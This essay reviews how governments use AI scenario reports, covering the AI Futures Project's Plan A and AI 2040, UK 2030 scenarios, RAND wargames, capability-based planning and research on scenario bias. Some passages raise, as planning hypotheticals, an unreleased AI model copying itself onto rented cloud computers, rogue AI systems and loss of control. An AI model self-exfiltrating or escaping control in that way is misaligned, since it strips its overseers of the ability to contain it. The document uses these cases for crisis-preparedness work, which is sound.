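The AI Futures Project recommends that governments carry out Plan A, though it does not expect them to, and predicts what would happen if they did. Alexander separates recommendation from prediction slightly differently in *Introducing Plan A*. In that account, America makes only good choices because the authors decided it would, while every other country behaves realistically, which includes cheating when it would benefit. The president's offer is therefore an assumption, while China's acceptance and the American economy's growth of about 50 per cent in 2032 are predictions.

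Readers struggled to tell which events were goals and which were included for realism. Richard Ngo, who had helped critique drafts, complained about this, and Larsen pointed to a supplement that sorts the events. The supplement may help some readers, but anyone who reads only the story will find assumptions and predictions in the same paragraph, written in the same style.

These predictions are also harder to check than those in *AI 2027*, because they apply only if governments adopt the plan. For now, critics can test them only by argument. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, for example, doubts that a rich economy could realistically grow by 50 per cent in a year. His objection is reasonable, but it casts more doubt on the promised payments to citizens than on the case for inspecting data centres.

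### Scenario scrutiny

Another reason for writing a story is to test policy proposals. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that most proposals for handling advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Scenario scrutiny means trying to write that story, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone in it is acting on their incentives.

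One proposal is that governments should retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as they have after earlier waves of automation. In a scenario based on this proposal, AI takes over office work and the office workers retrain for manual jobs. The writer must then decide whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it will be before automated researchers solve robotics and automate those too. With a slogan such as "beat China to AGI", the difficulty comes sooner, because the writer has to decide what the United States does with its lead as soon as it wins.

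The method also works on Plan A's own policies. Suppose the proposal is only that the United States and China slow AI research down together. Companies keep building data centres during the slowdown, because the plan allows it. The writer then asks what happens if the deal collapses in 2034. Both countries start racing again, and Kokotajlo estimates that they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. The race would be faster than the one the deal prevented, so the writer has to find a way to get rid of the extra computing power.

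The writer needs an arrangement that ensures each government's new data centres are destroyed if the deal fails. A promise isn't enough, because a government that has just decided to race has every reason to break it. In *AI 2040*, each side builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

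By this stage the writer has had to specify places, owners and a sequence of military moves that were not in the original proposal, which gives critics specific details to challenge. One reader quoted by thezvi cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen as a soft target for the United States. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable sites could tempt either side to strike early, or could be destroyed in a false alarm. A careful writer would need to answer both objections in the next draft.

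Writing a scenario has changed at least one of the group's own policies. The group wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing, they realised that inspectors would need verification technology that mostly did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this became one of their priorities in real life.

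A proposal that passes this test may still be a bad one. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The client should insist on seeing the blueprint but need not award the contract. The group also admits that writers can become more confident just from filling in the details, and that it is hard to tell from a story which details matter. The same people usually write both the policy and the story. They decide how China reacts, so they can make a weak policy succeed without noticing. A war game in which someone else plays China is a better check.

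### Objections to Plan A

Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon, and more detail about inspections will not persuade them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He suggests that the two sides agree now on a set of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make everyone more open to a pause. Each side could accept because each expects to be proved right. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, given how many supposed red lines people have already ignored.

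The hardest objection from those who accept the premise is political. Friedman argues that a shared fear of AI does not give the United States and China a deal both could accept. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment. An American president also cannot simply order the agreement's measures, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate must consent to treaties. The authors themselves estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

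The authors reply that China is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie, and that its leaders have the same reasons as everyone else to fear losing control. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo suggested that cooperation might resemble the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two coordinated constantly despite spying and mistrust. The comparison makes the plan look more plausible than it is, since those countries were already fighting the same enemy. The story does little to answer the objection about the American side, because the authors simply assumed a wise president. Friedman has a point that a stress test of a policy should not assume the political change the policy depends on.

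The group has since moved some way towards its critics. In August 2026 it published tentative proposals for starting with regulation at home and inviting China to match it later. It argues that slowing American companies should also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from American models and leaked methods. Friedman also wanted to start with something smaller than a grand bargain, but through narrow agreements between the two countries. Support for slowing down has grown within the industry as well, although neither that support nor these proposals show what Beijing would accept. Hamamoto notes that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that summer calling for an international effort to pace AI development, and that the head of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in September.

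Other critics fear the power that monitoring the world's computing would give governments. The authors answer that Plan A does not nationalise AI companies and spreads AI across many of them. They add that the US government already has strong powers over these firms, and that transparency would expose those powers to public view.

A more technical worry is that covert projects could use chips that inspectors miss. Alexander's introduction puts the share of existing chips that inspectors might miss at 1.5 per cent, slightly above the scenario's figure. The authors calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. A rough calculation, with an invented share for the leading company, gives a similar answer. If a company with 20 per cent of the world's chips could gain that advantage in a year, and speed depended only on chips, a project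 with 1.5 per cent would need about 13 years.

But speed also depends on algorithms, and under Plan A everyone publishes theirs. One commenter on the group's launch post feared that someone would find a method so efficient that a few hidden chips would be enough, and wanted penalties for researchers who share such ideas. The AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The plan instead tries to make most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden leaps using far less computing power than the leading projects have been rare. But humans did the research behind that record. According to the plan, billions of expert-level AI systems could join the search by the mid-2030s, although inspectors would be watching nearly all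 of them.

Finally, officials may never read the scenario. A reader quoted by thezvi joked about opening a draft bill with a 25,000-word novella set in Victorian London. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". In September 2026 the group added a one-page summary for policymakers, and later that month Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. The summary is short because it leaves out the story, so an official who reads only that page learns what the group recommends but has to trust that the plan survived scrutiny.

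### One long story or several short ones?

A long story is most useful for showing how one event leads to another. The UK's Take-Off scenario contains much the same elements as *AI 2027*, but only *AI 2027* shows that a small group of people might have to make the crucial decision within weeks, while a rival is two months behind. Someone drafting emergency powers needs that kind of detail, even if the date is wrong.

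The drawback is that the official sees only one path. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) warns that people who plan around a single scenario are more likely to anchor on a first estimate and let it distort everything that follows. Vivid detail adds to this risk because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project calls anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. *AI 2027* cannot show whether a policy meets that standard. A labour ministry that prepared only for the events in *AI 2027* would have no plan for a world like the UK's Slow Burn scenario.

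The five branches of *AI 2040* differ in how governments respond to AI, while the technology stays roughly the same, with superintelligence near in 2029. The British scenarios instead vary the world around government policy, so they can help an official find out whether a policy would still work if AI progress slowed. *AI 2040* is more useful for comparing policies once the official has accepted that superintelligence is near.

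A department can get some of the benefits of both a set of short scenarios and a single detailed one without writing 90 pages. It could use the short scenarios to find the future in which its policy looks weakest, then write out month by month how the policy would fare in that future. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a one-page story is better than none.

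## What do policymakers do with scenario reports?

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to officials who use its scenarios. In a stress test, they check how a policy would perform in each scenario. In backcasting, they start from the future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there. In the third, they imagine an unexpected shock and consider how it would affect their plans. Some governments and research institutes also act out scenarios in games, or use them to list what a government must be able to do in a crisis.

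The office hopes that every department will work from the same five scenarios, so that one ministry does not plan for mass unemployment while another assumes full tax receipts. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to its workshops. The office deliberately kept the scenarios broad, so each department has to work out what they would mean for its schools, hospitals or prisons.

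### A stress test of a retraining scheme

For each scenario, officials ask what would help or hinder the policy, how much its success would vary, and who would gain or lose. They then decide what to start, stop or change now, and prioritize actions that help in more than one scenario. This should give them a more resilient strategy, with clearer assumptions and a list of points at which it may have to change.

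Suppose a government offers a six-month course in managing and checking AI agents to anyone who loses a job to AI. The course has 100,000 places a year, general taxation pays for it, and ministers will judge it by how many graduates find work. The second column of the table below comes from the UK scenarios. The scheme is invented, and the last two columns show one way to apply the test.

| Scenario | What happens to workers by 2030 | How the scheme performs | What to change |
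|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses mostly hit junior roles, and some firms just hire fewer people. Few new roles appear | Places stay empty, because young people whom nobody hired have not lost a job and do not qualify | Admit first-time jobseekers |
| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some managers. Most find work, often for much less pay | The employment figures look good while many graduates earn far less than before | Judge the scheme by pay as well as jobs |
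| Augmented Growth | Routine roles disappear, but many new ones appear in running and overseeing AI | The course suits the new jobs, but many people who need it are still in work | Add part-time courses for people with jobs |
| Transformation Economy | From 2029 firms automate suddenly. Only half of those replaced find work, and new jobs are mostly manual or face to face | Applicants far outnumber places, the course teaches the wrong skills, and tax receipts are falling | Prepare courses in care and manual trades, and plan income support |
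| Take-Off | Unemployment is higher still, although the economy booms. People approve AI decisions they struggle to understand | The course prepares people to check systems that they can no longer check | Move most of the money to income support, and find a tax base other than wages |

Two of these changes look worth making immediately. Displaced workers take pay cuts in every scenario except Augmented Growth, so the government should measure pay from the start. Young people also have trouble getting a first job in at least three of the five scenarios. Large-scale income support is a harder case because it costs a lot and is needed in only two scenarios. The government could draft the law now and wait to see whether unemployment rises.

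The government cannot work out from the table how many places to fund, because the UK scenarios describe unemployment only in phrases such as "recession-era levels". For numbers, officials would need something like the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), built for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The model covers 2026 to 2030 and has three scenarios. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

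In an imaginary country with 35 million workers, 15 million of them in cognitive jobs, the modest scenario would add about 35,000 unemployed people, enough to fill roughly a third of the scheme's places for one year. The extreme scenario would leave nearly 3 million cognitive workers unemployed, enough to fill the scheme for almost 30 years. No single budget suits both, so how fast the scheme can expand matters more than its starting size. Officials should also add a row for a scenario where AI is very capable but firms are slow to use it, which the UK set lacks.

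Economists at Google DeepMind have done something similar on a larger scale. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judge eleven policies on how durable they are across scenarios, as well as on welfare, people's agency and feasibility. A more technical Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold. The payment does not depend on finding a job after retraining, so it could still work in the two scenarios where the retraining scheme fails.

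In the technical paper, an automated system of several agents assessed the policies. Such a system can test far more policies than a workshop could, but officials who receive a finished ranking miss the argument that produced it. If Wack was right that a scenario works only when managers revise their own understanding of the business, that argument is a large part of the benefit.

### Backcasting and shocks

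In backcasting, officials describe the future they want, either as a single vision or as outcomes they would want in any scenario. They then work backwards from 2030 to today, listing the actions and policies each stage requires and separating what the UK controls from what it can only influence. The exercise is meant to counter the habit of planning from present assumptions and seeking immediate gains. It should produce a shared vision and a "roadmap" for reaching it.

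For example, the government might want most people who lose a job to AI in 2030 to find another at similar pay within a year. Colleges would then need to be running the right courses in 2029, which means recruiting teachers in 2028. So in 2027 the government would have to find the money and start collecting data on which jobs are disappearing. The government controls the money and the data. It can influence what employers pay, but it has little control over how quickly AI improves. An official who began with today's budget might have put off the data collection, even though it is one of the first steps.

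Some of the benefits in Augmented Growth, which seems the obvious future to work back from, have causes that nobody would choose. AI is safe in that scenario partly because dangerous incidents pushed developers to improve it. Workers keep their jobs partly because computing power is scarce, so a government that also wants more data centres cannot simply copy this future. It has to decide which features it wants and find another way to get them, perhaps by requiring safety tests before an accident happens.

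RAND (2025) describes another attempt at backcasting on AI, a June 2024 workshop in Washington run with the Long Run Institute. The workshop combined backcasting with a second method.

The exercise on shocks is for events that officials consider unlikely but that would do a lot of damage, or a lot of good. The Government Office for Science suggests three places to look:

- Policies that officials expect to work might fail. Developers and governments might agree on safety checks, for instance, and then find that nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use.
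- Trends that officials expect to continue might stop. The office's example is that the big technology companies might fall behind and fail to catch up.
- Events that nobody expects might happen, such as worldwide support for common safety standards.

For each shock, officials ask whether it makes some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their own sector, and what contingency plans would help. This should give them a clearer idea of where they are vulnerable.

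The second kind of shock is especially useful because it can test assumptions that all five scenarios share. Even in the two slowest scenarios, AI is much more capable in 2030 than in 2026, so a policy could pass all five stress tests and still depend on that improvement. Officials can also use a shock to vary the timing. The retraining scheme might cope with 40,000 redundancies spread over a year but not with 40,000 in one week from a single employer.

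### How the health department adapted the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own use, and the office's report describes how. The department wanted to test its current strategies, find where they might fail and identify actions that would work in several futures.

The department began by assuming high AI capability, reasoning that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the strategic question was how the UK's health and care system would deploy it, govern it and benefit from it. It then reinterpreted the other uncertainties. "Access" became whether the system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI at scale. "Security" became whether rules can manage the risks without making the UK less competitive. "Adoption" came to include whether the health system builds its own capability or becomes locked into one supplier's platform, and "global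 cooperation" came to include whether the UK builds or buys its AI.

The department kept three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to put the system under more strain. It asked the same questions about all three. Some concerned strategy, such as readiness and sovereignty, and others concerned effects on the health system, the care system, patients, staff and fairness. This let the department compare, for example, staffing across the scenarios.

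Next, the department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector. It asked whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each would bring. It then anonymised the transcripts, coded them by theme and used the results to revise the scenarios, while keeping the office's underlying logic. The interviews gave people who run services a say in the scenarios that the department would use to test plans for those services.

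Leaving out Slow Burn and Open Frontier saved work, but both contain problems that a health department might want to prepare for. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. A hospital that had counted on AI to relieve a staff shortage would still be short of staff, a risk that none of the three remaining scenarios covers. In Open Frontier, hostile actors often disrupt critical infrastructure and rogue AI systems cause service outages. The department's approach suits decisions about what to do with powerful AI once it has arrived, but a future in which AI disappoints is at least as important when deciding how many nurses to train.

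### Acting inside a scenario

Officials running a stress test on paper can take their time deciding what everyone else will do, but in a game they have to make choices while other players disagree with them. In a game about the retraining scheme, for instance, the player acting as finance minister might refuse to expand it in the same week that applications surge, because tax receipts have just fallen.

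RAND has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one of them, "Robot Insurgency". The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players work out what the crisis means, discuss options from their staffs, and recommend one to the president. RAND designs each scenario as both an immediate crisis and a step toward transformative AI.

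Girven of RAND describes another game, "Two Moonshots", in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. At the same time, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the US government for immediate support. The players must deal with both problems together, because helping the company may look to China like the start of a race. RAND ran this game six times, and Girven reports that even experienced policymakers struggled with the mix of technical and geopolitical uncertainty.

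The largest of these reports, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026), concerns the economy and draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers, and the report concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. It also finds that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government now has. Finally, it sets out the capabilities and "playbooks", or prepared responses, that players thought the country would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control were all threatened at once.

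These findings are evidence of what informed people think of the government's tools. They provide little evidence about whether AI will cause mass unemployment, because RAND wrote the economic disruption into the games. The 26 games also weren't 26 independent tests, since they used only two scenarios and players who read the same briefing tend to worry about the same things. People who agree to play a game about AGI may also take the subject more seriously than colleagues who decline.

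The groups can also be small. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND series of ten games about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total, or about 12 per game. In a group of that size, one forceful player can change the recommendation. Running the game many times helps, because a worry that comes up in nearly every game is unlikely to be one person's obsession.

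On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The roughly 30 attendees included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. They received a background paper beforehand, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

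The organisers created five scenarios for 2030 by varying how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and the number of frontier developers and the gaps between them. In the first scenario, progress stalls. In the second, AI is advanced but still short of AGI, and society has become dangerously reliant on it. The other three involve superintelligence. In one it is controllable and held by several actors, in another it is controllable and held by a single actor, and in the last it is out of control.

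The main conclusion was that governments should prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The choice of scenarios made this conclusion likely, because the organisers picked futures that would draw attention to neglected security risks, and three of the five contain superintelligence. This selection is a sensible way to make security officials think about risks they have ignored, but it does not show how much of their budget those risks deserve.

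Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest a response to each scenario. If AI stalls, governments should promote its adoption and strengthen cyber defences. If it becomes advanced and widespread, they should manage the disruption and coordinate regulation. The responses to the superintelligence scenarios mostly involve international cooperation. But governments have to act before they know which scenario will occur, and some of the advice conflicts. The report recommends both removing regulatory barriers to AI adoption and finding areas where adoption may need limits, such as critical infrastructure and personal companionship. To do both, a government would first have to decide which uses to encourage and which to limit. Testing a single adoption policy against all five scenarios would have required making that decision.

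### From scenarios to capabilities

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for one, but its preparations failed against COVID-19 because they did not allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue against preparing mainly for whichever threat seems most likely.

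Capability-based planning, which is common in defence and homeland security, turns many scenarios into a list of things a government must be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the computers down, even if they don't know how likely the scenario is. If that legal power would also help in twenty other scenarios, it is probably worth having.

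To apply the method to AI, Mengesha and colleagues first built a library of scenarios. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each kind they set three axes with two outcomes each and looked for scenarios to fit the eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes were whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. They picked just under 30 scenarios in total, aiming for variety rather than likelihood.

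They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off AI systems already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The rater also gives a score from 1 to 3 for how effective the capability would be, and another for the harm or cost of using it.

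Finally, the government picks a rule for choosing among the capabilities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is needed there, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its harm is at most 2. In an invented example with four scenarios, containment scores 3 for effectiveness and 2 for harm in the first, so it counts. In the second it scores 3 on both, so it is too harmful. In the third it scores 1 on both, so it is not effective enough. In the fourth it is not needed. Containment counts in one of the four scenarios, so its overall score is 0.25. A government that cared only about ending the crisis could apply a stricter rule to the same ratings and require an effectiveness of 3.

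The team's own members have so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and they treat the results as illustrations. Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored near the top under most rules, but not under the one that counts only decisive capabilities. Coordination therefore seems to help in many crises but rarely to end them. When only decisive capabilities count, mobilising institutions scored just 0.04, while containing deployed systems scored highest, at 0.32.

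If a larger trial gave the same ranking, a government could start work before its ministers agreed which crisis was most likely. The first steps, such as naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking that officials have contacts in AI companies and allied governments, cost little. A sceptic could reply that the value of coordination was already obvious without a matrix, but the findings about preparation are more informative. Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed work in advance. In the loss-of-control scenarios, 62 per cent of the ratings showed a need that a government could not meet by improvising. The figure for cyber threats, where existing institutions could do more, was 36 per cent.

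Some loss-of-control scenarios also required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities. If the ability to detect a rogue system is useless without the power to shut it down, a government that has built half the capabilities may be barely safer than one that has built none. This would be a reason to build every capability needed for one kind of crisis before starting on the next, although 13 capabilities are too few to be sure.

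Mengesha and colleagues criticise both of the UK's existing tools. The risk register requires an estimate of likelihood, and the assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes many of the AI crises they have in mind. They think *AI Scenarios 2030* explores possible worlds but pays too little attention to actions and capabilities, though they accept that exploring worlds may be a necessary first step. They found that every crisis in their library fitted at least two of the five British futures, but that the crises fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn.

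The criticism is partly fair. The Government Office for Science left policy out on purpose and added the three exercises so that departments could supply it. But each department has to do that work itself, and the report includes no step for combining the results into one government-wide list. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has clear responsibility for drawing up such a list for AI. The list could go in Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered 23 of the country's general capabilities for responding to emergencies.

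However, the capability method would miss much of what the British scenarios cover. The team preferred crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, because those make it easier to say when a government should act. The slow loss of jobs and tax revenue in Transformation Economy has no clear moment for action, so a retraining scheme would probably never appear on the list. Governments need some way of planning for gradual changes like this as well as for crises.

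The method would also take a lot of work. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, so with five ratings per cell, one complete set would need up to 9,100 judgements. The team suggests that language models could do some of the rating, once someone has checked their ratings against those of experts. Even a complete matrix would not show when a government should invest in a capability, or whether the government already has it.

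### Use and effect

There is good evidence that officials use AI scenarios, but much less that the scenarios have changed a decision. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 set to stress-test policies and that there is regular demand for them, but it does not name a policy that failed such a test or that a department then changed. The health department's account describes how interviews changed the scenarios, but not what the scenarios changed in the department's strategies. RAND describes its games as tools for testing strategies and improving crisis decisions, but does not identify a decision they improved.

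The games have had a documented effect on research, though the result was another report for officials to read. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five RAND games with interviews and a literature review to examine how businesses and civil society could help manage AI risks that governments cannot handle in time.

Scenario reports may have had effects that nobody has published, because advice to ministers is often confidential. Policies also usually change for several reasons at once, so even the officials involved may not know how much a workshop contributed. A department could make the effect easier to see by writing down its policy and budget before a stress test, then recording which changes the test prompted and which of them the minister accepted. This would not prove that the changes were wise, and finding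 out whether scenarios improve judgement would require experiments.

The clearest case of scenarios shaping a government's plans has little to do with AI. In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List, which it based on 15 National Planning Scenarios. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, so the list leaned heavily towards terrorism too. The department did not keep the scenarios up to date, and they continued to influence the list long after the threats had changed. Britain could repeat this mistake if every department adopts the same five AI futures as its baseline, because anything those futures leave out would then be missing from every department's plans.

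## Does working with scenarios improve judgement?

Psychologists and management researchers have tested scenarios in experiments since the early 1980s, though on diplomatic crises, fisheries and freight rather than AI. People tend to overestimate how likely a scenario is when it is described in detail, and an official reading about AI in 2030 could easily make the same mistake. Comparing several futures can lead people to choose more flexible plans, but the evidence for this is thinner.

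### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about possible events in 1983 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

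Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought it was especially common when the added detail supplies a cause. People naturally ask how likely a breakdown in relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland. That probability is fairly high, which raises their estimate of the chance that both events will happen.

Oversight may explain part of the Istanbul result. No forecaster there saw both questions, and an analyst in the first group who had not thought of Poland as a way for relations to break down might reasonably have raised an estimate on being reminded of it. Scenarios are supposed to correct that kind of oversight. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same error when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have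 had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second answer.

Long stories make the problem worse, because every added step lowers the probability of the whole. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has only about a 35 per cent chance, even though a reader who checks the steps one at a time will find little to object to. The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends challenging each detail separately. In its example, an imaginary futurist tells a story about China and an arms race, and is asked how they know that the country will be China.

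The same arithmetic can mislead critics, because 35 per cent is the chance of that particular story, and other stories could have the same ending. If two other routes led to that ending, each with a 10 per cent chance, the ending would have a 55 per cent chance. Multiplying out the steps of a single story such as *AI 2027* can show that events will probably not unfold that way, but it cannot show that superintelligence is unlikely.

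Judging probabilities by imagining scenarios can also make people overconfident in plans. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who do this will rate an outcome produced by a coherent chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, as more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A ten-step plan with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step will fail about two times in three, even though it is unlikely to fail at any particular step.

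The wording of a question affects how often people answer it wrongly. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65 per cent of the students wrongly gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 instead, the error rate fell to 25 per cent. It fell to 11 per cent when students also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating how many met both conditions.

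A scenario workshop could copy this by asking, "Out of 100 futures that start from today, in how many do companies automate AI research by 2030? In how many of those does one of the companies lose control of its AI systems?" The method may work less well for scenarios, since 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men, but it takes almost no effort to try.

### Too much probability for too many futures

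Writing several stories instead of one does not solve the problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting and scoring predictions from political experts. In the resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, and "foxes", who are open-minded and self-critical. The foxes consistently beat the hedgehogs, according to LeCompte's review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*. They also learned more from surprises. After an unexpected result, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory prescribed, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

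Tetlock also tested whether scenario exercises would improve the experts' judgement. The exercises divided the possible futures of countries such as Canada and Japan into more and more specific outcomes, and the experts imagined how each could come about. This led them to assign too much probability to too many outcomes, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 per cent. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs, who tended to dismiss stories that did not fit their big idea.

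In an invented example, an expert gives a 70 per cent chance that a country will stay much as it is and a 30 per cent chance that it will change radically. The expert then imagines four different ways in which it could change. Each now seems quite possible, so the expert gives each one 20 per cent but lowers the status quo only to 60, which brings the total to 140 per cent. Scaling the figures down to total 100 leaves the status quo at 43 per cent and radical change at 57. The expert now thinks radical change is more likely than not, despite having learned nothing new about the country.

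An official who works through all five UK scenarios could end up in a similar position. Each scenario comes with causes and consequences, and the report gives no probabilities that the official could use to correct their own estimates. None of the scenarios has AI in 2030 about as good as it was in mid-2026, so officials working through them don't spend time imagining that outcome.

Tetlock later helped to run a larger test with a more encouraging result. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that Tetlock and his colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,600 forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught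 people to imagine new futures and use decision trees, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The probability course taught them to look at how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

Scenario training improved forecasting accuracy over no training, and probability training improved it more. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

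Scenario training helped mostly when a question had just opened. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, untrained teams had an average score of 0.42 in the first week, and teams with scenario training had 0.36 (lower is better). In the last week the untrained teams did slightly better, at 0.22 against 0.24. Imagining alternatives may be most useful when there is little news, although Mellers and colleagues did not test this explanation. In the second year they dropped scenario training and kept the probability course.

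The tournament is the best evidence that scenario methods can make forecasts more accurate. But the course also included a remedy for the error Tetlock had found earlier, so it is hard to say whether imagining scenarios or the remedy improved the forecasts. The questions were also much easier to settle than most questions about AI. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012, and the average question closed after 102 days.

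### Confidence, framing and flexibility

Most of the studies that favour scenarios did not measure accuracy. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, looked at the ranges that business students put around their forecasts of things such as a company's profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so this was probably an improvement.

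By contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. The students forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, offer two possible reasons why this result differs from Schoemaker's. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

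Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. For example, a person might support a scheme that saves 90 per cent of jobs but oppose one that loses 10 per cent. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just finished a thorough exercise may well feel that they decided wisely.

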